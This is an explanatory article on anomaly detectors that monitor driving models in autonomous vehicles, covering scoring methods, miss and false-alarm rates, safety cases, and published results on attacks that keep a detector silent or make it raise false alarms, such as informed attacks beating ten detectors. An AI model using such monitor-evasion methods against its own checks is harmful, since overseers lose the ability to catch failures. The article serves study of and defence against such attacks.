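# How AI anomaly detectors in autonomous vehicles fail under adversarial attack and misread context, and how a safety case quantifies it

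## What does an anomaly detector do in an autonomous vehicle, and how can it fail?

An anomaly detector in an autonomous vehicle is a learned component that monitors the driving model, the main learned software that perceives the road and drives the car. The detector uses sensor data, or signals inside the driving model, to compute an anomaly score, which measures how abnormal the current situation is. When the score exceeds a threshold that engineers chose beforehand, the detector raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, in which the car slows down, stops in a safe place or asks a remote human for help.

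*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) splits the work of an autonomous system into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software identifies objects and lanes in the recordings, planning software predicts what may happen and picks a course, and controllers carry it out. Engineers vouch for this pipeline only inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the vehicle to drive itself). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the car industry's usual definition of this domain, from the standard SAE J3016, which also allows limits on geography and time of day.

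The domain is a description in words, while the driving model learns from a finite set of recordings, and the two never match exactly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with a traffic-sign detector for a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not learn the rare sign because so few training images show it. Researchers call inputs unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution. Checking the car's position would reveal that it had left Europe, but to detect that a sign on a Belgian road is rare, the car needs something that examines the sensor data or the model's response to them.

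### Why the driving model cannot raise the alarm itself

Neural networks usually attach a confidence to each answer, and low confidence could in principle serve as the alarm, but a network can mislabel an obstacle without its confidence dropping. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) trained several image-labelling networks on 200 photographs from Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and tested them on photographs of real road obstacles absent from the training images. With 19 categories to choose from, the conventional networks labelled 63 to 77% of the obstacle pixels as drivable ground. Their confidence dipped only along the borders between regions, so it gave no warning over the obstacles themselves.

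Two hundred images is a tiny training set, so a commercial car should make this error far less often. But wrong answers often come with high confidence, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to add a monitor that runs alongside the network. According to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a model with useful confidence values could instead answer "I do not know".

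### One alarm, from the sensors to the remote human

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, built such a monitor into a Volkswagen ID.3 at Clausthal University of Technology. In one test, a person lay down in the car's path in a parking lot. A camera fed both the perception network, whose training data included pedestrians but none lying down, and the anomaly detector, which flagged the person as abnormal. The flag triggered an emergency stop, and the car recorded the scene.

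In this design, an alarm can also switch the car to simpler perception that uses no machine learning. Fixed rules group the points from the lidar (a laser range sensor) and treat a rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. If that does not resolve the problem, an operator in a control centre can change the driving mode, order a stop or steer the car remotely. The team staged a few scenes, did not measure error rates, and had not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler perception.

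After the first encounter, the team retrained the perception network on the recorded scene. On the next run, the network recognised the person on the ground and the detector raised no alarm. The person was in as much danger as before, and the detector was right to raise no alarm only because the perception network could now handle the scene. Nobody can therefore judge whether an alarm is correct without knowing what the driving model would have done.

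Commercial fleets also use second systems that do not necessarily score abnormality. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This layer checks the plan, which can be legal and collision-free but still based on a wrong reading of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle burning on the road ahead while the lane past it is clear. In that case, Waymo relies on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to signal that the car should take another route or turn round.

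The last link is a remote human who answers questions from the car but does not watch it continuously. The car's software may reject the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Several companies told *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, that their cars often pull over by design if the connection is too slow. All seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the safety record depends on those staff.

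An autonomous vehicle can correctly ask for help and still do something unsafe. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past. There was no crash, according to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

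A detector that raises too many alarms is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because the car's requests for confirmation and its stops can both cause harm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco during which its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a confused robotaxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way.

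### Four outcomes and two error rates

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tested a detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twice a second, one program described the camera image in words, and a language model judged whether anything in the description might confuse the car. They staged 50 anomalies, including stop signs pictured on billboards, trucks carrying traffic lights, and an elephant in the next lane. The worked example below uses counts calculated from the rates they reported.

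| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly in view (50) | Correct alarm: 46 | Miss: 4 |
| No anomaly in view (1,585) | False alarm: about 350 | Correct silence: about 1,235 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the detector raises no alarm, which here is 4 / 50, or 8%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations in which it raises one, which is 350 / 1,585, or about 22%. Each rate uses only its own row, so neither depends on how rare anomalies are.

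Elhafsi and colleagues counted detections and false alarms differently. They counted an anomaly as caught if the detector raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, even late. They counted false alarms separately for each half-second observation. At two observations a second, a 22% false alarm rate produces nearly 1,600 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, more than any car could stop for.

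The table also equates "anomaly" with "danger". That is fair in this simulator, where the staged scenes made the car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. On real roads the two do not always coincide, because, as Dario and colleagues stress, a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones. They therefore score a monitor by how it handles the model's errors. The "residual hazard" is the dangerous cases the monitor lets through, and the "availability cost" is the safe cases it wrongly rejects.

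### Why a good AUROC does not settle the miss rate

A lower threshold catches more dangers and raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid committing to one threshold and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the scores separate two classes over all thresholds. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives a direct reading of it. Pick one abnormal and one normal input at random, and write s for the anomaly score:

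AUROC = P(s(abnormal) > s(normal)) + ½ P(s(abnormal) = s(normal))

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of dangerous scenes, even at the same false-alarm rate. In a hypothetical example, detector A scores 90% of dangerous scenes above every ordinary scene and the other 10% below every ordinary scene. Detector B scores every dangerous scene above 90% of the ordinary scenes and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If each threshold is set so that 5% of ordinary scenes cause an alarm, detector A misses 10% of the dangerous scenes, while detector B misses all of them because the ordinary scenes that cause its alarms score higher than every dangerous one.

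Real detectors show similar gaps. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, a 2026 audit, tested surveillance-video detectors with each threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames. Even when training and test footage came from the same collection, the median detector raised 26,406 false alarms an hour on video with 36,000 frames an hour.

Elhafsi and colleagues ran two older detectors on the same 50 anomalies, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary drives. The first detector caught 30% of the anomalies and the second caught 48%. On the drives that contained an anomaly, the second detector's false alarm rate rose to 37% at moments when the anomaly was out of view.

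Miss rates also depend on the test. For one detector of unfamiliar images, *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports a miss rate of 4.98% under the original test and 35.32% under a held-out one. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because many papers use the label "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" and it has more than one meaning. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, it is the miss rate at a threshold that lets 95% of normal inputs pass, while in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in learned control systems, it is the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies.

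### Two ways to fail

An adversarial attack is an input or physical change designed to make a learned system err. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a specially designed patch in the scene makes the sign-recognition network miss a stop sign, and the car may not stop. If the car has an anomaly detector, the attacker needs a patch that also keeps the anomaly score below the threshold. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks among the errors that occur on inputs resembling the training data, which a detector that only looks for unfamiliar images may miss. However, they are describing imperceptible changes, and a conspicuous patch gives a detector more evidence.

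Contextual misinterpretation occurs when a system perceives the objects in a scene correctly but misjudges what the scene means. Elhafsi and colleagues' main example comes from real driving, where Tesla cars encountered trucks carrying traffic lights that were out of use. The cars correctly recognised the traffic lights but treated them as working signals. A detector that makes the same mistake takes the scene for an ordinary junction and raises no alarm. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, judged road scenes. It rated one truck carrying a traffic light as normal, but its answer did not mention the light, so it is unclear whether the model misjudged the light or overlooked it.

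Either failure can cause a false alarm as well as a miss. An attacker who wants to block a street can design a harmless object that raises the anomaly score above the threshold. The detector in the CARLA tests once raised an alarm over "a building by the road" without any attack.

### Why a safety case needs the error rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*, describe it as a company's formal explanation of how it decides that a car may drive on public roads without a human driver. Suppose the claim is that the car stops for people in its lane. The argument might be that the driving model recognises nearly all of them and the anomaly detector catches most of the rest, with test results as the evidence. A defeater is a specific reason why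 the claim might be false or the evidence inadequate, for instance that nobody in the tests was lying down. The argument also needs a number for "most of the rest". The detector's miss rate is the share of scenes the driving model cannot handle in which the detector raises no alarm, so a rate of 8% means 8 missed scenes in every 100, and a rate of 70% means 70. Hodge and colleagues add that the case must hold for as long as the car is in service, and its surroundings keep changing, so a miss rate measured before launch needs checking again on the road.

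## How does a learned detector decide that a scene is abnormal?

Most detectors learn only from recordings of normal driving, because engineers cannot collect examples of conditions that nobody has foreseen. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) points out that if engineers had such examples, they would use them to train a better driving model. The detector therefore computes the anomaly score s(x), which measures how far the current input x lies from the normal recordings, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds the threshold τ.

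Engineers usually set the threshold τ from the normal recordings too. If 95% of the normal scores lie below τ, about 5% of similar normal scenes should cause a false alarm. This procedure uses no dangerous scenes, so it controls the false alarm rate but doesn't measure the miss rate. The scenes the detector misses depend on how it computes the score.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts it until it copies normal images well. The list is too short to describe every possible image, so the network has to rely on regularities of normal scenes, and it should copy an unfamiliar scene badly. The score is the average squared difference between the image x and its copy x′, over a width of W pixels, a height of H pixels and C colour channels:

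s(x) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

Stocco and Calzana used this score in SelfOracle, a monitor for a simulated car that steers by camera. They fitted a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to the errors from normal laps and used it to set a threshold that only a chosen share of normal errors, such as one in 1,000, would exceed. Then they added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

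Bad weather and darkness alter most of the image, so a score averaged over all pixels suits them. But an object 40 pixels square fills less than 0.2% of a 1280 × 720 image, so even a completely wrong copy of it barely changes the average.

The network may also copy an unfamiliar object accurately, in which case the detector can miss it. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained GANomaly, a more elaborate copying network, on 6,239 real street images without riders, bicycles, motorcycles or trains. GANomaly compares compressed versions of the image and its copy instead of their pixels. It copied a motorcycle as cleanly as everything else. With one version of the score, the detector flagged 3 of the 957 test images that contained the excluded objects. With another, it flagged 53% of those images and 49%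 of the ordinary ones, which is close to chance. The test was somewhat unfair because some of the labelled objects were tiny or invisible, but the same method had worked well on images of single handwritten digits.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows why a network can copy abnormal inputs well. Suppose every normal input is a pair of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A network can compress each pair to its average and rebuild it by writing the average twice. It turns (1, 3) into (2, 2), so that anomaly gets a positive score. But it copies (1000, 1000) perfectly and gives it a score of zero, although no training input is close to it.

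The general proof covers linear autoencoders, which use only weighted sums. The best such network keeps the d directions in which the normal data vary most. Write these directions as the columns of a matrix V, with VᵀV = I. The network turns an input a, written as a row, into aVVᵀ. For any input of the form a = cVᵀ,

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The copy is exact however large c is, so an anomaly can lie any distance from the normal data and still score zero. Practical networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly outside the range of their training data. Bouman and Heskes trained a network on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 and found an image resembling none of them with an error of 0.014, while the best-copied training image had an error of 8.47. Regions where the network copies anomalies this well did not appear in every training run, and an engineer who has only normal data cannot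 tell whether a particular network will fail on future inputs. An attacker can search for these regions.

Giving the network less capacity does not by itself solve this. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite errors. If normal data lie along the horizontal and vertical axes of a graph, a linear network that copies both axes must also copy every point between them, such as (3, 4), so it misses anomalies there. A network with too little capacity may keep only what the normal groups have in common, so it copies normal inputs badly and raises false alarms. The paper's remedy includes training the network on deliberately disturbed inputs and penalising it for reproducing the disturbance, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance used in training.

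### Distance in a network's feature space

A network that recognises objects turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. A detector can compare features instead of pixels. Write φ(x) for the features of the image x, μ for their mean over the normal recordings and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

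D(x) = √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)]

It measures the distance from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction. In a hypothetical detector with two features, the first rises with the number of vehicles in view and the second with the number of wheels. After scaling, the mean is (5, 5), each feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, because more vehicles usually bring more wheels. For a scene that differs from the mean by (u, v), the formula becomes

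D² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36

If the normal features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 1% of normal scenes have a distance above 3.03, so the engineers choose 3.03 as the threshold.

| Scene | Features | Difference from mean | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | (7, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.11 | No alarm |
| Cars in flood water | (6, 4) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | Alarm |

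The traffic jam is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but vehicles and wheels increase together there, as they normally do. On the flooded street, water hides the wheels and breaks the usual relation between the two.

A single mean and covariance describe one cloud of points, while normal driving may form several. If daytime and night-time scenes form two separate clouds, the mean falls in the gap between them, and a scene in that gap scores zero although no recording resembles it. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by storing the features of every normal scene xᵢ and measuring the distance to the closest:

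s(x) = minᵢ ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖

It needs a more complete collection of recorded scenes in return, because a harmless scene missing from the collection will also score high. Both methods depend on the network's features, so neither can separate a working traffic light from one lying on a truck if the network gives them nearly the same features.

### Scores from the driving model's own outputs

A classifier computes one raw number zᵢ for each category, and the softmax function turns these numbers into confidences that add up to 1:

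pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is 1 minus the highest confidence. The energy score uses the raw numbers directly:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the raw numbers for car, cyclist and pedestrian are (10, 4, 3) in one image and (6, 0, −1) in another. Softmax depends only on the differences between the three numbers, so the confidence in "car" is 99.7% for both images. The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −6.0 for the second. The higher energy marks the second image as more abnormal, because the network responded more weakly overall.

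These scores take almost no computation, but they fail when the driving model is confidently wrong, because a large raw number for the wrong category gives both high confidence and low energy. They also don't apply to a network that outputs a steering angle, because it has no categories, and an object that the driving model overlooks may have no output to score. According to Dario and colleagues, most detectors of these kinds were designed to classify whole images, and few exist for the harder task of finding objects within them.

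### Prediction error over time

A world model is a network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given the recent past and the machine's actions. If it is trained only on normal operation, it should predict abnormal events badly. The detector can therefore score a scene by the prediction error, the squared difference between the predicted and actual next state. If the world model outputs a range of possible futures, the detector can also compute an uncertainty score before the next state arrives, using the average width of that range.

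Ward, Ho and colleagues compared several families of detectors in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). They used a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in data-centre cables. The main failure was a dropped cable. They set each threshold by conformal calibration, which uses held-out normal runs to fix the false alarm rate, so that about 85% of normal runs should pass.

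| Score | Failed runs flagged | Normal runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95% | 88% |
| World-model prediction error | 88% | 88% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 46% | 81% |
| Distance to nearest normal embedding | 55% | 81% |

The evaluation had only nine failed and seven normal runs, so a single run changes a figure by over ten percentage points. The gap between the world model and the single-frame methods is still large, and earlier frames should help in detecting a dropped cable. In one run, the uncertainty rose quickly before the grippers dropped the cable.

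The uncertainty also rose during aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that a changed background colour could also cause a false alarm. A detector can also miss a dangerous scene if the scene is easy to predict. A truck carrying traffic lights moves like any other truck, so a world model may predict the next image well while the driving model brakes for a signal that is not in use.

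### A detector built on language models

Elhafsi and colleagues' detector asked a language model about the scene twice a second. Many of the same researchers then looked for a method fast enough to control a moving robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into a quick comparison and a slower judgement.

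For the quick comparison, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning. The system stores embeddings e₁, …, e_N from past normal operation. For the current embedding e, the simplest score is

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. A score near −1 means that the robot has seen something very similar before. To set the threshold, the researchers scored each stored embedding against all the others and took the 95th percentile of the scores. This is the nearest-neighbour method again, with features that reflect the meaning of a description.

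An alarm starts the slower stage, in which a large language model reads a description of the scene and decides whether to continue or switch to one of several safe options, such as landing a drone in a nearby field. A fast robot may lose those options while it waits for the answer. The planner therefore computes a route to each safe option at every step and requires all the routes to share their first K steps, where K is the longest expected wait. Every option stays reachable while the robot follows the shared part, and in practice the robot usually slows down.

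Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the chosen safe area within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plan. The proof assumes that a safe plan exists at the start, that the robot moves as its model predicts and that the language model's answer arrives within K steps. It does not cover a missed alarm or a bad choice by the language model.

In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the planner always reached the chosen area. An earlier planner that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the danger was detected succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. In the hardware tests, GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 43 metres. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, during which the car covers 262 metres. The quick comparison, including the object detector,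 took about a twentieth of a second on a computer small enough for a drone.

The slower stage is there to dismiss harmless alarms. When a real drone's camera picked up a keyboard on the ground for the first time, the comparison raised an alarm and the language model correctly let the drone land. In a text-only test with an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning intervened in 89% of the hazardous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The slower stage can also dismiss real hazards. If the quick stage caught 95% of hazards and the slower stage independently confirmed 89% of those, the whole system would respond to about 85%.

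Sinha and colleagues also tested the detection stage on the simulated driving scenes of Elhafsi and colleagues.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on the object detector's features | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4 judging a list of objects | 74% | 19% |
| Embeddings of the list from Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings of the image from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 86% | 5% |
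| CLIP, with normal recordings only from routes that never pass an anomaly | 99% | 57% |

The Mistral result does not include perception errors, because the simulator supplied the correct list of objects. The two CLIP rows differ only in the stored recordings. When the recordings came from other streets, the detector flagged more than half of the normal scenes because the streets looked slightly different. A car that leaves its recorded routes would have the same problem.

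The 89% and the waiting times come from the language models of 2023 and 2024, and much stronger models exist now. Later work has moved away from text descriptions. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses embeddings of the image itself, and Ward and colleagues take time into account, which their nearest-embedding score did not. They list delay, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and invented details as open problems for detectors that use a language model to judge a scene.

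### Unusual scenes and dangerous scenes

All the scores above measure how unusual an input is, or how uncertain a network's prediction is, but safety depends on the probability that the driving model fails on that input. The keyboard was unusual but harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe the opposite case, a sign detector whose training settings gave the best overall score but left one sign unlearned. That sign lies within the range of the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar images can't be expected to flag it.

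Dario and colleagues use the term "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that a particular model cannot handle acceptably. Because the scope depends on the model, a software update can change which scenes are dangerous even if the roads stay the same. A monitor can learn to detect such inputs directly by training on the driving model's errors. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, recorded where a camera-based driving model disagreed with human drivers and trained a second model to predict those disagreements, to warn the driver early. Disagreement with a human is an imperfect proxy for danger, since two different manoeuvres can both be safe.

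In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) checked what they call out-of-distribution detectors against a robot arm's actual failures on three tasks. They tested two small image networks: a three-layer convolutional network and a slimmed-down ResNet-18.

| Task | Three-layer network: failures flagged | Three-layer network: successes flagged | ResNet-18: failures flagged | ResNet-18: successes flagged |
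|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39% | 26% | 60% | 66% |
| Can | 7% | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| Lift | 8% | 13% | 47% | 49% |

In five of the six comparisons, the network flagged successes more often than failures. These small networks could not recognise the failures from single images. However, both were classifiers working on images of successes and failures, and neither computed a standard score such as Mahalanobis distance or energy, so the test did not measure how well standard detectors of unusual inputs would have done. The claim that such detectors miss failures on familiar inputs is therefore supported by the argument rather than by this test.

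RoboMD searches for a robot's weaknesses before deployment. It uses labelled successes and failures to learn which changes to a scene, such as different lighting or a differently coloured table, make the robot fail. Given one success and one failure, it ranked the failure as riskier in 76 to 84% of pairs, depending on the task, where guessing would give 50%.

Another kind of monitor reads the internal activity of the network controlling the robot while it runs. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the named fact was true at least 90% of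 the time when the feature was active, including in attempts held out for testing.

At each step t, the monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over three recent periods and how often it switched on or off. These numbers form a vector z_t, and the score is a weighted sum:

s_t = wᵀz_t + w₀

The weights w and the constant w₀ come from fitting the score to labelled successful and failed attempts, so it measures resemblance to past failures instead of novelty. The alarm sounds when the score stays above the threshold for several frames. Because the score is a sum, we can see which features raised it. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the explanation is that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

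In simulation, the researchers moved and rotated objects until π0.5, one of the networks, failed in 30% of its attempts. The monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of the successful attempts. A comparison monitor that used all the internal activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. The alarm came a median of 10 steps after the failure had begun. Because this is early detection rather than prediction, a car needs enough room to stop when the alarm comes.

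The results on a physical robot were much weaker. The main monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with uncertainty ranges that include chance. One reason is that the operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left few frames of failure to learn from. A combined version, chosen before the fitting, caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm when the robot placed a pot and a lid on a stove. When the robot stacked cups, that version caught every attempt that failed at the second cup. It missed all the attempts that failed at the first cup, because they ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

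## How can an attacker make the detector stay silent or raise false alarms?

An attacker who wants the detector to miss a danger must meet two conditions at once. The driving model has to do something dangerous, and the anomaly score has to stay at or below the threshold. Write x for what the sensors would record without the attack, δ for the attacker's change, Δ for the set of changes the attacker is able to make, and f for the driving model, which turns sensor data into an action. With s for the anomaly score and τ for the threshold, as before, the attacker's problem is:

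find δ in Δ such that f(x + δ) is dangerous and s(x + δ) ≤ τ

A false alarm needs a change that leaves the driving safe but lifts the score:

find δ in Δ such that f(x + δ) is safe and s(x + δ) > τ

Sometimes the driving model is already making an error, such as failing to detect a person lying on the road. The attacker then only has to lower the anomaly score to keep the detector silent.

"Dangerous" refers to what the car does, so a wrong label alone does not qualify. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, the network confuses an unfamiliar sign with another sign, but both require the car to stop. Similarly, *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on a robot as successful if it takes the robot out of a set of safe states, defined by its distance from people, its speed and the objects it may touch. The paper's attacks on two networks that control robot arms succeeded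 in 50 to 67% of attempts, depending on the type of violation.

Most published tests define Δ by a limit ε on the change to each pixel. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 steps, which people hardly notice. Someone at the roadside cannot edit the camera image and must use signs, objects or light instead. Pixel tests therefore measure how fragile a score is but don't show how often an attack on a road would work.

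### Why invisible changes can move a score

In a hypothetical detector, the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and each weight is either +w or −w. An attacker who knows the signs changes every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by nwε. Random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so the score typically changes by only √n · wε. With a million pixels, the attack moves the score 1,000 times as far as the noise does.

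Real networks are not simple sums, but software can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, change the pixels accordingly, and repeat. A detector that handles sensor noise well may therefore still fail against an attacker.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to make image classifiers resist attack, and most had failed. Several groups tried instead to detect altered images and reject them, which looked easier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They were designed to find tampering instead of unusual scenes, but some of their scores resemble those of a car's anomaly detector. One detector measured how close an image was to the training images in a network's feature space. Another switched off random parts of the network and measured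 how much its answers varied.

The test images were handwritten digits and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Carlini and Wagner first altered images to fool the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then used full knowledge of the classifier and the detector to search for images that fooled both. The table gives results for three detectors on the digits. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of 2.05.

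| Detector | Caught when the attacker was unaware | Attack success when the attacker was informed | Average change the informed attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra category for altered images | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot altered images | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Variation in answers when parts of the network are off | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

The two trained detectors caught nearly all attacks by an attacker who didn't know about them, but none by an attacker who did. To evade them, the informed attacker needed changes only 10 to 13% larger than with no detector.

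The detector based on variation was the hardest to beat. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the first informed attack, but after Carlini and Wagner reformulated the attacker's objective, the attack's success rate rose to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much safer than it was, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no attack can succeed.

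Other detectors depended on properties specific to the test images. One worked on the digit images because their edge pixels are almost always black and the attack had made them slightly grey, but it could not distinguish altered colour photographs from the originals. The feature-space detector failed on the photographs even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals.

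On the photographs, the informed attacker beat every detector with changes too small to see. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers must test a detector against strong attacks from someone who knows how it works. They also asked researchers to report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%, because a useless detector can still have good overall accuracy.

### Attacks without full access

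Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Many attackers know less. They may be able to send images to a copy of the detector and see its scores, or they may only see whether the car slows down. They can still train a substitute model, design the attack on it, and hope that the attack transfers to the real detector. It often does, because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on the same patterns.

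Carlini and Wagner tested whether attacks transfer between models by splitting the training images in half and training one defended classifier on each half. For the classifier with an extra category, attacks designed on one copy fooled the other 98% of the time. These attacks changed the image by 5.3 on average, more than twice what the attacker needed with full access. But attacks on ordinary classifiers already needed a change of 5.1 to transfer that well, so the detector increased the required change by only 4%. This attacker still knew the design and had similar training data, and an outsider may know less about a commercial car.

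A detector has some protection against attacks designed for a different architecture. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tested attacks designed against each of seven detectors on the other six. The attacks transferred mostly between detectors with similar architectures.

An attack on a component that several detectors share can work against all of them. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked the autoencoder that several detectors use to compute reconstruction errors. The attack was not tailored to any one detector, yet with ε of 3/255 or 4/255 it generally pushed the AUROC of all three detectors to 0.5 or below. Several of the anomaly detectors described earlier use public networks such as CLIP. An attacker can download the same network and would then lack only the stored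 recordings and the threshold.

Changes to the surroundings may also still work after a software update. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that such changes can remain effective across models and tasks because every version of the software has to interpret the same scene.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Unlike a car with only an ordinary classifier, a car with an anomaly detector can reject its own classifications. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this helps less than it seems to.

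Tramèr considers a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε around an ordinary image x if it labels x correctly and if, for every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and that withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered image x̂, it works as follows:

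1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds something, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Let x′ be the image it finds. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

For any input within ε of x, the system either gives the correct label or rejects the input. It accepted x′, which is within ε of x, so its label for x′ is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

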